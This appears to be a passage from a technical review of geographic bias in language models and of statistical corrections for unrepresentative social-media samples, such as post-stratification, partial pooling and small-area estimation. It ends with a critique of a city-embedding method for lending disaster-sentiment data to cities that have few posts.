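The model in the two-city example had no information about the city. Modern text encoders often have some, because many posts name a place that also appeared in the encoder's training text. That text also covers places unevenly. Wu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Social Biases Behind Location Names in Contextual Word Embedding Models*, counted the names of US counties in text used to train BERT and ELMo, another language model from 2018. For each of eight social measures, such as income per person and the share of mobile homes, they compared the 5% of counties with the highest values to the 5% with the lowest.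 On most measures, one group's names appeared more than four times as often as the other's.

The embeddings had a matching slant. Where the difference between the groups was statistically significant, the names that appeared more often lay closer to positive adjectives such as "delighted", and the others lay closer to negative ones such as "desperate". However, word embeddings tend to place frequent words near positive ones and rare words near negative ones, according to van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*. They found that apparent bias against Black names in regional social-media data came entirely from how often the names occurred. The slant against some counties may likewise arise because people rarely mention them, rather than because the mentions are hostile.

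Either kind of slant could affect a classifier. Wu and colleagues tested a BERT-based program that sorts disaster tweets into eight categories. They took tweets about people affected by Hurricane Harvey and changed only the county named in each. The probability the program gave that a tweet was about affected people changed with the county.

The link between these changes and social conditions is less certain. Among the counties with the highest and lowest 1% of probabilities, the median correlation with 34 social measures was 0.442, but selecting only extreme counties exaggerates correlations. Across all US counties, the median p-value was 0.021. With about 3,100 counties, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.04.

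Rarely mentioned places also tend to have less distinct embeddings. In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022), BERT's embedding of "France" had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the embeddings of 21 other countries, compared with 59 for "Haiti". (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.) But frequency explained only 8% of the variation in how similar a country's embedding was to the others.

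The consequences were larger when the model had to fill in a country name missing from a Wikipedia sentence. It was right 42% of the time for frequently mentioned countries and 26% for rarely mentioned ones. When Zhou and colleagues gave it 1,000 extra sentences about each of 20 countries, performance improved by 13% for those countries and fell by 3% for the rest, a trade-off like the one between urban and rural users.

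Newer encoders are also sensitive to names. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, took summaries of films and books and made 20 versions of each, changing only the names of people and countries. If an embedding reflected only the plot, the versions would have a cosine similarity close to 1. For the film summaries, the average was 0.885 for a Google model, 0.779 for the larger of two OpenAI models and 0.681 for the most sensitive of the 14 models.

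This sensitivity to names is not necessarily an error. A program that locates posts needs embeddings that change with the place name. It can be an error in a sentiment model, where two otherwise identical complaints about flooding can receive different embeddings because one names a city that is common in the training data and the other a town that is not. The study changed people's names and country names together to produce these figures, so they do not show how much of the effect comes from place names.

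### How well language models fit the English of different places

People write differently in different places, so a model can fit posts from some places better than others, even when the posts don't name a place. In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (2024), Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi measured this with English-language tweets from areas around 927 airports. To keep topics similar, they built each sample from 250 tweets, one for each of 250 common words, such as "family" and "health". This gave them 86,186 samples from 130 countries.

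Dunn and colleagues computed the perplexity of six language models on each sample. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty per word. The penalty is again minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which here is the word that came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, and a lower perplexity means a better fit. They rescaled the results so that 0 is the average over all samples and 1 is one standard deviation worse.

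On this scale, the largest model from the OPT family averaged −1.17 for the United States and −0.84 for the United Kingdom, but 1.06 for India and 1.38 for Malaysia. Smaller models showed much the same pattern, as did the BLOOM family, which was trained on different data. The differences between countries did not follow population or income per person, and international air travel did not predict how well the models fit local areas. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) also found no link between a place's population and how accurately models could locate it. Models were more accurate for places in countries that their training text mentioned often.

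High perplexity may come from unfamiliar grammar or unfamiliar local names, and it does not show that a classifier would mislabel the posts. Perplexity also differed much less between US cities than between countries, so the study is weak evidence of a problem in, say, small Californian towns. The study tested OPT and BLOOM models from 2022 with no more than 3 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards.

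### Tests of current models

Current models encode far more knowledge about the world than earlier ones, which can make their answers depend more on the place name. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models that accept images, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They showed each model satellite and aerial images from 43 disasters and asked whether buildings were damaged. Some requests began with a sentence that named a place but did not mention a disaster.

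Without a place name, the models reported damage in 7.4% of images of intact buildings and 68.5% of images of damaged ones. Adding the image's true location, a place known for a disaster, raised these figures to 12.6% and 72.7%. Adding a false location without a well-known disaster lowered them to 2.5% and 54.5%, so the models missed more real damage. They would plausibly also miss more damage in towns without a famous disaster when those towns are named correctly, but the test did not check this.

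Uneven training text appears to be a cause. Two language models with public training data had learned more about the disasters mentioned more often in that data. Across ten open-weight models, naming the place and date had a larger effect for better-known disasters, and the effect disappeared for recent disasters that the models did not recognise.

In three families of models, the effect of naming the place and date grew by 11 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Chen and colleagues also examined the ten models' internals and found that the place name left the information about the image intact but changed how the models reached their answers. A model can therefore give a biased answer even when its embedding of the evidence is good.

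The models' stated confidence differed little between false alarms and correct reports of damage, with medians of 85 and 90 out of 100. Telling the models to rely only on the image cut the effect of the place and date from 14.5 points to 3.3, but it also reduced the detection of real damage by 21.3 points.

*Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) found a similar dependence on names. Six of seven language models judged a neighbourhood's safety mainly by its name and hardly at all by its coordinates. The judgments followed real violent crime to some extent. In Los Angeles they also followed the neighbourhood's demographic make-up more than crime could justify, while in Chicago crime and demographics were too closely linked to separate. Removing the name would remove the useful information along with the stereotype. Models that were better at distinguishing a city's neighbourhoods also had stronger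 stereotypes.

A more accurate model can also make errors that are more geographically concentrated. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) tested six "decision models", which give a probability for each of a set of labels instead of writing text. On everyday photos, mostly from the United States, the four with public weights were right 63% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for an older classifier trained for the task. But the four models' errors were three to five times as clustered in space as the classifier's, on a measure that corrects for the number of errors.

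When asked about traits such as intelligence and work ethic, all six models also gave lower ratings to residents of places with high infant mortality, although location gives no basis for such ratings. GPT-6 Luna rated almost every place about 5 out of 10 for intelligence, but the small differences between places still followed infant mortality. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) had found the same tendency in earlier models.

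Information about location can also improve predictions. Wongso and colleagues also gave the models photos of plants and animals, and multiplied the models' predicted probability for each species by a separate estimate of how likely that species was at the photo's location. On one of the two species datasets, this raised the accuracy of the four models by 25 to 27 points and reduced the clustering of their errors by more than four-fifths.

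## Can reweighting or statistical pooling correct the imbalance?

Reweighting can correct a biased average if every group has posted and analysts can tell the groups apart. Pooling can make an estimate based on a handful of posts more stable by using data from other places. Both can also make estimates worse, and neither can recover the views of a group that is absent from the data.

### Post-stratification

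Post-stratification reweights the groups in a sample so that their shares match known population shares. Suppose that 80% of a region's residents are urban, but urban residents wrote 950 of the 1,000 posts in a dataset. If 40% of urban posts and 70% of rural posts are negative, the raw share of negative posts is

0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 70% = 41.5%.

To correct it, analysts divide each group's share of the population by its share of the posts, and give every post in the group that weight. An urban post gets 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84 and a rural post gets 0.20 / 0.05 = 4. The corrected share is

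0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 70% = 46%.

The correction costs precision, because 50 rural posts now determine a fifth of the estimate. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted posts that would give about the same precision. For weights w, it is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (950 × 0.842² + 50 × 4²) ≈ 679.

Reweighting raises the standard error from about 1.6 points to just under 2, a small increase compared with the 4.5-point error it removes. The increase is larger when the sample contains fewer rural posts. If only 5 of the 1,000 posts were rural, each would have a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would be 116. If none were rural, the weight would be 0.20 / 0, which is undefined. Analysts could then merge rural and urban residents into one group, but they would have to assume that both feel the same.

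Even with plenty of rural posts, the method assumes that the people in a group who post resemble those who don't. Suppose half the rural residents have lost power and cannot post, and 90% of them would have written something negative. The true negative share is then 80% among rural residents and 48% across the region. The weighted estimate stays at 46%, and researchers cannot detect the error from the posts alone.

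Analysts also have to weight by the right groups. In the invented region of Ashby, Brenton and Colby, the target figure is 35% negative, but the expected raw share is about 26%. Weighting by city raises it to only 29%, because a single weight for all of Colby cannot make up for its missing evacuated residents. Analysts would recover the 35% if they knew which users were under an evacuation order and weighted by that. *Making Online Polls More Accurate*, a 2025 guide to statistical methods for online samples, notes that the choice of variables matters more than the choice of model.

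Analysts often have only location to weight by. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026), for example, weights visits by phone users from each census tract by the ratio of the tract's population to the number of its residents in the data. It describes this kind of adjustment, called post-stratification, as routine for both phone records and geolocated social media.

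*Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025), which estimates well-being in US counties from 2.6 billion posts, gives noisy counties less weight to make the overall results more stable. Because these weights rise with population, they also reduce the influence of small counties. Analysts who want small places to count for more need weights that do the opposite.

Developers can also apply weights during training, so that a mistake on a rural post counts more. Shahbazi and colleagues list this among the standard fixes, along with drawing extra examples from the smaller group. Johnson and colleagues' balancing experiment showed that changing the training mix can help one program much more than another.

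### Tests on county health

The results of post-stratification are usually hard to check because nobody knows the true values. County health is an exception, since official statistics exist for most US counties. *Reducing Sampling Bias in Social Media Data for County Health Inference* (Culotta, 2014) used 4.31 million geolocated tweets by 1.46 million users to predict 27 health-related statistics for the 100 most populous counties, including obesity, smoking and the share of people without insurance.

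For each county, Culotta calculated the share of users who used words from each of 80 categories, such as sleep or positive emotion. Culotta then trained a regression model on 80 counties to predict a health statistic from these shares, and used it to predict the statistic for the other 20. No state had counties in both sets, so the model could not succeed just by identifying a county's state.

Culotta then weighted the users by gender and race, after inferring both. First names indicated a gender for 48% of users, and a classifier based on profile descriptions assigned a race to 32%. If a county was 60% female but women made up 30% of its users, each woman counted twice. The weights cut the prediction error by 4.3% on average (for example, from 10% to about 9.6%) and improved the predictions for 20 of the 27 statistics.

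The gain is modest, and the weights behind it are unreliable. Across the counties, the inferred share of women correlated at only 0.02 with the census share. The correlation for Black and Hispanic residents was better, at 0.56, but the inferred share was far too low in counties where they are the majority. Every county also had at least 845 users, so the test provides little evidence about places with very few. *TED-On* (2019), a framework for finding errors in studies of online behaviour, uses Culotta's research as a case study and warns that people may not disclose sensitive health problems on Twitter. If only certain kinds of people disclose them, weighting by gender and race will not correct the resulting bias.

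Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, tested reweighting on 2,041 counties, some with as few as 100 users. They predicted death rates from heart disease and suicide, average life satisfaction, and the share of adults in poor or fair health. They inferred the age, gender, income and education of 6.06 million Twitter users from their language, then weighted each user by their group's share of the county's census population divided by its share of the county's Twitter users. To correct for several variables at once, they used raking, which adjusts the weights to match the census on one variable after another and repeats until all of them match.

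The table gives the correlation between predicted and official figures, averaged over the four outcomes. Without weights, it was 0.640.

| Variable used for weighting | Standard weights | Repaired weights |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.487 | 0.624 |
| Gender | 0.641 | 0.639 |
| Income | 0.599 | 0.674 |
| Education | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| All four, by raking | 0.541 | 0.634 |

Standard weighting by age worsened the results most, lowering the correlation for life satisfaction from 0.445 to 0.239. Only weighting by education gave a clear gain on average, and it was small.

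Giorgi and colleagues trace the damage to two problems. First, programs that infer age or income pull their estimates towards the average of their training data. In the typical county, the median inferred age was 22.1, compared with a census median of 39.3 and an estimate for Twitter users, derived from Pew surveys, of about 29. The programs therefore identified too few older users, and reweighting gave those few enormous weights.

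The second problem is that small samples leave some groups almost empty. If 18% of a county's adults are over 65 but only one of its 100 users appears to be, that user gets a weight of 18, and one person's vocabulary represents 18% of the county's adults.

To address both problems, Giorgi and colleagues first adjusted the inferred ages and incomes to match Pew's national figures for Twitter users, then merged neighbouring age or income bands until each contained at least 50 users. The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of these two steps.

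A third repair adds k imaginary users to each county, distributed as in the census. If a group has N_g of the county's N users and makes up a share P of its population, its estimated share of the sample becomes

(N_g + kP) / (N + k).

With k = 10, the single user over 65 would have a weight of about 7 instead of 18. As k grows, every weight approaches 1 and the correction disappears.

With all three repairs, weighting by income alone raised the average correlation to 0.677. The gain was largest for life satisfaction (from 0.445 to 0.542) and small for suicide (from 0.614 to 0.626). Giorgi and colleagues call the combination "Robust Poststratification" in the version published in 2022. They chose the settings by comparing scores on the same four outcomes, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

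Weighting a sample to match the census does not always make predictions more accurate. Raking on all four variables brings the sample close to the census on each of them, at least according to the inferred traits, but it lowered the correlation by almost 0.1. This may be partly because the regression model was trained on official figures and could already compensate for any skew that all counties share. Weights could then help only where the skew differs from county to county. There are no official figures for training a sentiment map, so weights might help more there, but analysts would have no way to confirm that they had.

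Post-stratification has also done well at estimating population size. *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019) inferred users' age and gender in 32 languages, then estimated how likely each group was to be on the platform. The correction gave more accurate population estimates for European regions. Population size is easier to estimate than opinion because an analyst who knows what share of a group uses a platform can calculate the group's size without assuming anything about what the members who don't use it think.

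### A sample can match the census and still behave differently

*Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses* (Girardini, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses phone data to test the assumption that people in the sample resemble others in their group. It compares the movements of about 760,000 phone users in Phoenix, Boston and New York with the American Time Use Survey, in which a representative sample of people record how they spend a day.

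They sorted daily routines into four types and calculated two sets of weights. The first set matched the phone users to the census by age and income. The second also matched the mix of routines within each age and income group to the survey. Phone data weighted with the second set were 9.7% closer to the survey than the raw data and 10.4% closer than data weighted with the first. These figures imply that weighting by age and income alone brought the phone data no closer to the survey.

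The 9.7% figure partly reflects the use of the same survey for both the weights and the test. The improvement over the raw data was 17% for the sequence of places people visited in a day, which the weights did not use directly. But the same approach would be difficult for disaster posts, because analysts would need a representative survey of how each group felt during the fire. Having such a survey for every town would make the posts largely unnecessary.

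### Partial pooling

Reweighting cannot help a town like Ashby, whose estimate is noisy but not biased. Unequal weights would only add to the noise. Partial pooling can help by estimating a quantity for one place from both its own data and data from other places. It is a compromise between a model that treats all cities alike and one that fits each city separately.

Suppose a town has n labelled posts and the variance of a single label is s². The variance of the town's own average is then s²/n. Other towns, the donors, supply so many posts that their average has almost no noise, but it differs from the town's true value by a bias b. If the estimate gives the donors a weight w and the town's own posts the rest, its expected squared error is

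(1 − w)² s²/n + w²b².

The first term is the noise that remains from the local posts, and the second is the bias imported from the donors. The sum is lowest at

w = (s²/n) / (s²/n + b²).

Donors should therefore get more weight when there are few local posts and less when the donors are very different. For a town with 11 posts, a label variance of 0.25 (the highest possible for a yes-or-no label) and donors that are 15 points off, the best donor weight is about 0.50. This weight halves the squared error from 0.023 to 0.011 and reduces the typical error from 15 points to 11. With 1,000 local posts, the best donor weight would be only 0.01.

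| Weight on donors | Squared error if donors are 15 points off | Squared error if donors are 30 points off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (local posts only) | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 0.50 | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| 0.86 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| 1 (donors only) | 0.023 | 0.090 |

At a weight of 0.86, pooling still helps if the donors are 15 points off. If they are 30 points off, the squared error is almost three times what it would be using only the town's own 11 posts. Machine-learning researchers call this negative transfer, a loss of accuracy in one place caused by learning from places that differ from it.

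The formula also implies that pooling is more accurate than local data alone as long as the weight on the donors is less than twice the best weight. If the donors are 30 points off, the best weight is 0.20, so any weight above 0.40 makes the estimate worse than using local data alone. A method that always gives donors a weight of 0.86 makes this town's estimate worse whenever they are more than about 17 points off.

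In practice, nobody knows b. An analyst could estimate it by comparing the town's posts with the donors' posts, but the average of 11 posts has a standard error of 15 points, so the comparison could not reliably distinguish a harmless donor from a harmful one. This check is least reliable for towns with the fewest posts, which are also the towns that most need to borrow.

### Small-area estimation

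Government statisticians have long faced the same problem with surveys that reach only a few households in each county. They use methods called small-area estimation to produce local figures from such small samples. A standard one is the Fay–Herriot model of 1979, which a US programme uses to estimate poverty in every county, according to *The Two Cultures of Prevalence Mapping* (2021).

The model first predicts each area's value from characteristics that are known everywhere, such as census or administrative data. It then combines the prediction with the area's own survey result:

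estimate = γ × local result + (1 − γ) × prediction, with γ = σ² / (σ² + V).

Here V is the sampling variance of the local result, and σ² measures how much areas typically differ from their predictions. The weight on the prediction, V / (σ² + V), is the best donor weight from the previous formula with σ² in place of b². Because each county's own deviation is unknown, the model uses the typical deviation across all counties.

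Pooling makes the estimates better on average, but it tends to make them worse for counties that are far from their predictions. If the typical deviation from the prediction is 15 points, the prediction gets a weight of about 0.50 in any area with 11 responses. In an area that is actually 30 points from its prediction, the squared error is 0.028, compared with 0.023 from local data alone.

Where an area has no data, γ is zero and the estimate is just the prediction, as *Estimating the prevalence of anemia rates among children under five* (2022) points out in a study of Peruvian districts. A map can therefore show a figure for a place where nobody responded, based entirely on places with similar recorded characteristics. Better predictors reduce σ² and make such figures more trustworthy, which is also the hope behind choosing donor cities with learned embeddings.

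Social-media data can also serve as predictors instead of as the sample. *A Spatial Fay-Herriot Model* (2026) develops the method for predictors from non-traditional data, and cites earlier research that used Twitter data to improve local estimates of food spending in Italy. The tweets only have to correlate with what the survey measures, even if they don't represent the residents, and the survey data determine how much weight they get. *Social Media Data for Population Mapping* (2026) combines Facebook user counts with socio-economic data to produce near real-time population figures, but reports sizable uncertainties.

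### Pooling and reweighting together

Multilevel regression and post-stratification combines pooling with reweighting. A model with partial pooling estimates the answer for every group defined by a combination of traits, such as young rural women in one state, even if the group has few or no respondents. Analysts then average these estimates, weighting each by the group's share of the census population. A group with no respondents no longer prevents the calculation, but its estimate comes from the model rather than from its members' answers.

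*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) tested this on the 2024 US presidential election. In October 2024, GPT-4o, a language model, inferred demographic traits, 2020 votes and current candidate preferences from the profiles and posts of about 1,050 X users, only about 20 per state. After pooling and post-stratification, the method picked the winner in 50 of 51 contests, missing only Nevada.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because most states are not competitive and the model also used each state's 2020 results. The estimated gap between Republicans and Democrats was off by about 7.3 points overall, compared with 3 points in the seven swing states. Cerina attributes the larger errors elsewhere to pooling, which pulled lopsided states towards the national average. The model's 90% intervals were also overconfident, containing only 61% of the true results.

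The model's largest error for any demographic group was underestimating Hispanic voters' shift towards the Republicans by 17.8 points. Census weights could not have prevented this, because they adjust only Hispanic voters' share of the total, not the model's estimates for them.

The effect of a correction can be hard to judge without a true figure to compare with. *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates* (Ferres and Gauvin, 2026) applied the combined method to call records from one phone company in Santiago, Chile. The richest of five socio-economic groups made up 31.1% of the population but only 14.4% of the users. The correction lowered the average radius of gyration, which measures how far people travel from the centre of their movements, from 24.2 to 20.2 km.

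The changed mix of groups cannot explain that drop. The richest group had the largest radius in the raw data, so giving it more weight should raise the average. Reweighting the five raw group averages by their census shares gives about 24.9 km. Ferres and Gauvin acknowledge that their model averages logarithms, which gives a lower result than the method used for the raw figure, and this probably accounts for much of the drop. Their corrected figure also describes weekdays in May, while the records span three months and include weekends.

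They also tried a version that used users' home locations but not their socio-economic group, which is closer to the data most social-media analysts have. For the poorest group, this version moved the estimate less than half as far as the full model did, to 18.2 km instead of 14.4 km. Location is a weak substitute for personal traits when rich and poor people live in the same district.

### Adding a less biased measurement

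A second source of data can reveal how the first is biased, which no reweighting of the first can do. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues tested this in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026), using 9.6 million reports of problems such as rats and damaged streets that New York City residents made to the city's 311 service from 2021 to 2023. The reports covered 139 types of problem in 2,292 census tracts.

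The reports alone are ambiguous. A tract with few complaints about rats may have few rats, or it may have residents who don't complain. Balachandar and colleagues therefore added 1.04 million ratings from five kinds of government inspections: streets, parks, rodents, food businesses and consumer complaints. They removed inspections prompted by complaints because those inspections would have carried over the bias in the reports.

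Their model learns an embedding for each tract, which draws on neighbouring tracts, and one for each type of problem. Multiplying the two embeddings element by element and adding up the results gives a predicted inspection rating, r. A second equation gives the probability that someone files a report:

P(report) = σ(αr + θ · X).

X holds the tract's demographic data, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The coefficient α measures how strongly reporting responds to actual conditions, and θ measures how much it depends on who lives there. Where inspections exist, r is known, so the model can estimate both. For types of problem that are never inspected, it uses the average coefficients from the inspected types, which assumes that people's reporting habits are similar for inspected problems such as rats and uninspected ones such as noise.

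Balachandar and colleagues trained the model on 18 months of data and tested it on the next six, repeating this for 13 overlapping periods. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.53 with the inspection ratings, compared with 0.10 for a version trained only on reports. The city rates each street only about once a year, and the researchers assumed that a rating stays the same until the next inspection. Some test ratings may therefore repeat ratings from the training period, which may explain some of the model's accuracy.

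In the model, reports were also more likely to come from tracts with higher incomes, more graduates, more White residents or a denser population, even when conditions were equally bad. A city that sent its inspectors wherever complaints were most frequent would therefore neglect poorer areas. For disaster posts, a small random survey in some of the affected towns could serve the same purpose as the inspections. It would show how far the posts differ from residents' views and give analysts an estimate of b that does not depend on the posts.

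Most of the improvement in New York came from the inspection ratings, not from combining them with reports. When Balachandar and colleagues removed most of the ratings, the reports kept rodent predictions useful, while a model trained only on the remaining ratings did little better than chance. For the other four inspection types, the reports, though numerous, were almost unrelated to the ratings and added very little.

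## How can learned city embeddings let data-poor cities borrow data?

Pooling a town's posts with those of other cities helps only if the cities are similar enough, and the town's 11 posts are too few to show whether they are. Ma and colleagues use city embeddings to compare cities by their census and hazard data, which exist even for places where nobody posted. Each city then borrows labelled posts from the cities most similar to it.

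The method first trains one sentiment model on posts from all cities. A separate model turns each city's census and hazard data into an embedding. Each city then gets its own copy of the sentiment model, adjusted with its labelled posts and those of the donor cities with the nearest embeddings. The study's February 2026 version covers the Californian wildfires. The October version adds Hurricane Helene and changes some details.

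### One sentiment model for all cities

The shared model receives the text of a post, along with figures on movement in the same city on the same day. The text goes to a Transformer encoder, a neural network that represents each word in the context of the words on both sides. Ma and colleagues chose a small encoder because the posts are short, averaging about 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) and never reaching 40. The encoder produces one vector per token, and the vector for a special marker at the start represents the whole post. The model applies a linear transformation to this vector, then a function that squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. The result is the text embedding, h_t.

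The movement figures come from phone data, supplied by Spectus in the February version and Veraset in the October one. Ma and colleagues combine daily trips between census tracts into city-level features, and a small network turns these into a mobility embedding, h_m. A fusion network F takes the two embeddings, joined end to end, and produces a combined one:

h_f = F([h_t; h_m]).

The classifier turns h_f into probabilities for negative, neutral and positive.

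The phone data are not linked to individual users, so all posts from one city on one day share the same movement figures. These figures can show that hardly anyone in the city is travelling, but not whether the person who wrote "still here" has evacuated. They may also work partly as a label for the city and date. Either way, the model can give the same phrase different probabilities in two cities.

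In the first of two training stages, the labels come from Mistral-8B, a small language model that matched the human labels on 75.4% of posts, the best result among eight models. The model is instructed to test for negative content first and to choose "neutral" when unsure, so a post that mixes grief with thanks is likely to be labelled negative, and an ambiguous one neutral. This stage trains the mobility encoder, fusion network and classifier but keeps the text encoder frozen.

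In the second stage, training continues on posts labelled by people, but both encoders are now frozen and only the fusion network and classifier change. The text encoder therefore never learns from the disaster posts. Freezing it reduces the risk of overfitting to a small set of labels, but any bias it attaches to place names stays in its embeddings, and the fusion network and classifier have to correct for it.

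### City embeddings from census and hazard data

The city encoder, φ, is a separate network. For each city c, it takes a list of features, f_c, rather than any posts, and outputs the city embedding, z_c = φ(f_c).

The features include 59 variables on topics such as income, rents, jobs and commuting, mostly from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Ma and colleagues selected 22 of them for their importance to social vulnerability and disaster risk. They then screened 79 others for overlap by repeatedly dropping the variable with the highest variance inflation factor until every factor was below 5, which left 37 of them. (A factor of 5 means that the other variables predict 80% of a variable's variation.) They calculated city values by averaging the tract values, weighted by population.

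The February version's summary of these variables gives the average census tract a median of 203 rooms per home, while the October version gives 5.1. At least some columns in the February summary must have the wrong labels. If only the labels were wrong, this would not affect the embeddings, because the encoder does not use variable names.

The last feature is a hazard risk score, for wildfires in California and hurricanes in Florida. Differences in this score also determine which cities the encoder should place close together. Training therefore needs only the features, which are available for 938 Californian cities, including the 909 without usable posts.

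Training on all 938 cities makes the embeddings less dependent on coincidences. With 29 cities and about 60 features, the encoder could fit its training examples with an accidental pattern, such as risky cities in the sample having more carpoolers. That pattern is less likely to hold across all 938. Training also picks cities with equal probability, so a village has as much influence on the encoder as Los Angeles. In the shared sentiment model, by contrast, a city's influence grows with its number of posts.

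### The ranking loss

Each training example consists of an anchor city A and three others, chosen by how much their risk scores differ from A's. The positive city P differs from A by at most a threshold τ₁. The semi-positive city S differs by more than τ₁ but at most τ₂, and the negative city N differs by more than τ₂. Suppose risk is scored from 0 to 5, and τ₁ is 0.5 and τ₂ is 1.5. If A scores 3.0, P could score 3.2, S 4.0 and N 0.5.

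The encoder is trained to minimise

L = −log σ(λ[sim(z_A, z_P) − sim(z_A, z_S)] + (1 − λ)[sim(z_A, z_S) − sim(z_A, z_N)]).

z_A, z_P, z_S and z_N are the four city embeddings, and sim is the cosine similarity between two of them, which runs from −1 to 1. The logistic function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) turns any number u into a value between 0 and 1. The setting λ, also between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two gaps in square brackets. The loss L falls as the weighted sum of the gaps rises. This is meant to place P closest to the anchor, S next and N furthest away.

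If the three similarities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, both gaps are 0.4. The weighted sum is then 0.4 for any λ, and the loss is −log σ(0.4) = 0.513.

### "Similar" mainly means "similarly at risk"

The encoder takes census variables as inputs, but its loss does not reward placing socially similar cities close together. A town of wealthy homeowners and a town of farmworkers who rent count as a close pair if they have the same wildfire risk. If one town borders a forest and another is surrounded by suburbs, their different risks make them count as far apart even when their census figures are identical. Because the risk score is also an input, the encoder could in principle minimize the loss by using that score and ignoring the other 59 inputs.

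In the February version, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of training examples is "driven by wildfire exposure alone". In the October version, they call the embeddings "risk-ordered" and warn that closeness does not show that two communities are equivalent. But they also repeatedly describe donors as "structurally" similar or related, which suggests a broader similarity than the loss trains the embeddings to capture.

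The loss also does not rank cities with similar risk. Across Californian census tracts, the score averages 1.08 with a standard deviation of 1.54. Since it cannot go below 0, a large share of tracts must score at or near 0. A low-risk city may therefore have hundreds of possible positive partners, and which one ends up nearest depends on side effects of the census inputs.

The risk score hardly varies in Florida, where it averages 4.56 with a standard deviation of 0.28, less than a fifth of California's. City averages probably vary even less, so the encoder has little to learn from, and small differences in risk may determine which cities count as similar.

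The risk score may itself contain some social information. It comes from the National Risk Index of FEMA, the US disaster agency. According to *Measuring changes in natural hazard risk with FEMA's National Risk Index*, the index multiplies what is exposed to a hazard by how often the hazard occurs and the share typically lost, then combines this expected loss with scores for social vulnerability and community resilience.

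Different combinations of these factors can produce the same score. A town with $2 billion of property and a 1% yearly chance of fire has the same expected loss as one with $200 million and a 10% chance, if a fire destroys the same share of property in each. The towns' residents may have very different incomes and experience of fire, and may write about fire differently.

### The middle city can drop out

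The loss does not enforce the three-way order either. Multiplying out the sum inside σ gives

λ sim(z_A, z_P) + (1 − 2λ) sim(z_A, z_S) − (1 − λ) sim(z_A, z_N).

At λ = 0.5, the middle term is zero, so the loss depends only on P and N, not on where S is.

With other values of λ, the loss depends on S again but still does not place it in the middle. Above 0.5, the loss pushes S away from the anchor, and below 0.5 it pulls S closer, with no penalty for overshooting. The table compares this loss with an alternative that gives each gap its own penalty, −log σ(gap), and adds the two penalties.

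| λ | sim to P | sim to S | sim to N | Order | Loss as published | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | As intended | 0.513 | 1.026 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | S closer than P | 0.513 | 1.074 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.30 | N closer than S | 0.459 | 1.196 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | S closer than P | 0.497 | 1.284 |

The published loss for each of the three wrong orders is equal to or lower than the loss for the intended order, whereas separate penalties give the intended order the lowest loss. Losses are comparable only within a column. Ma and colleagues note that their loss encourages the order through a combined signal and does not enforce the two inequalities separately. Neither version reports the value of λ, the thresholds or the settings that control borrowing.

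The intended order may still emerge, because a city that is S for one anchor is P or N for others, and an encoder whose output changes smoothly with risk would tend to place it in between. However, the loss does not guarantee this order.

The loss also keeps falling as the similarities become more extreme. At λ = 0.5, it reaches its minimum of 0.313 when P has a similarity of 1 to the anchor and N has −1. The February version reports that the encoder sometimes gives extreme similarities to particular pairs of cities, and the loss may help explain this. Ma and colleagues attribute it partly to choosing examples by wildfire risk alone.

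### Choosing donors and weighting their posts

Once the encoder is trained, the method finds the K cities most similar to each target, leaving out any with a negative similarity. In the October version, only cities with labelled posts can be donors, so a Californian target has at most 28 candidates. The city most similar to it may well be one of the 909 excluded for having no labelled posts. The February version's formula allowed any of the 938 cities to be a donor, so a target could have been matched mainly with cities that had no posts.

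Each post from donor j gets the weight

α_ij = exp(γ sim(z_i, z_j)) / Σ_k exp(γ sim(z_i, z_k)),

where i is the target city and the sum runs over its K donors. A higher γ concentrates the weight on the most similar donors. The target's own posts each have a weight of 1.

The method then fine-tunes a copy of the shared model for the target. Both encoders remain frozen, and only the fusion network and classifier change. If D_i is the target's set of labelled posts, |D_i| is their number and ℓ is the usual penalty for one post, training minimises

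(1/Z) [Σ ℓ over D_i + Σ_j α_ij (Σ ℓ over D_j)], with Z = |D_i| + Σ_j α_ij |D_j|.

Dividing by Z, the total weight, turns the sum into a weighted average. The shared model has presumably already trained on the donors' human-labelled posts, so this step mostly changes how much those posts count for one city.

Suppose a target has 10 posts, and γ is 5. Donor A has a similarity of 0.9 and 20 posts, and donor B has a similarity of 0.8 and 300 posts. The weights are

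α_A = e^4.5 / (e^4.5 + e^4.0) = 0.62 and α_B = e^4.0 / (e^4.5 + e^4.0) = 0.38.

A appears to have more influence, but the weights apply to each post, and B has 15 times as many.

| City | Posts | Weight per post | Total weight | Share of total | Share if each donor's weight is divided by its post count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7% | 91% |
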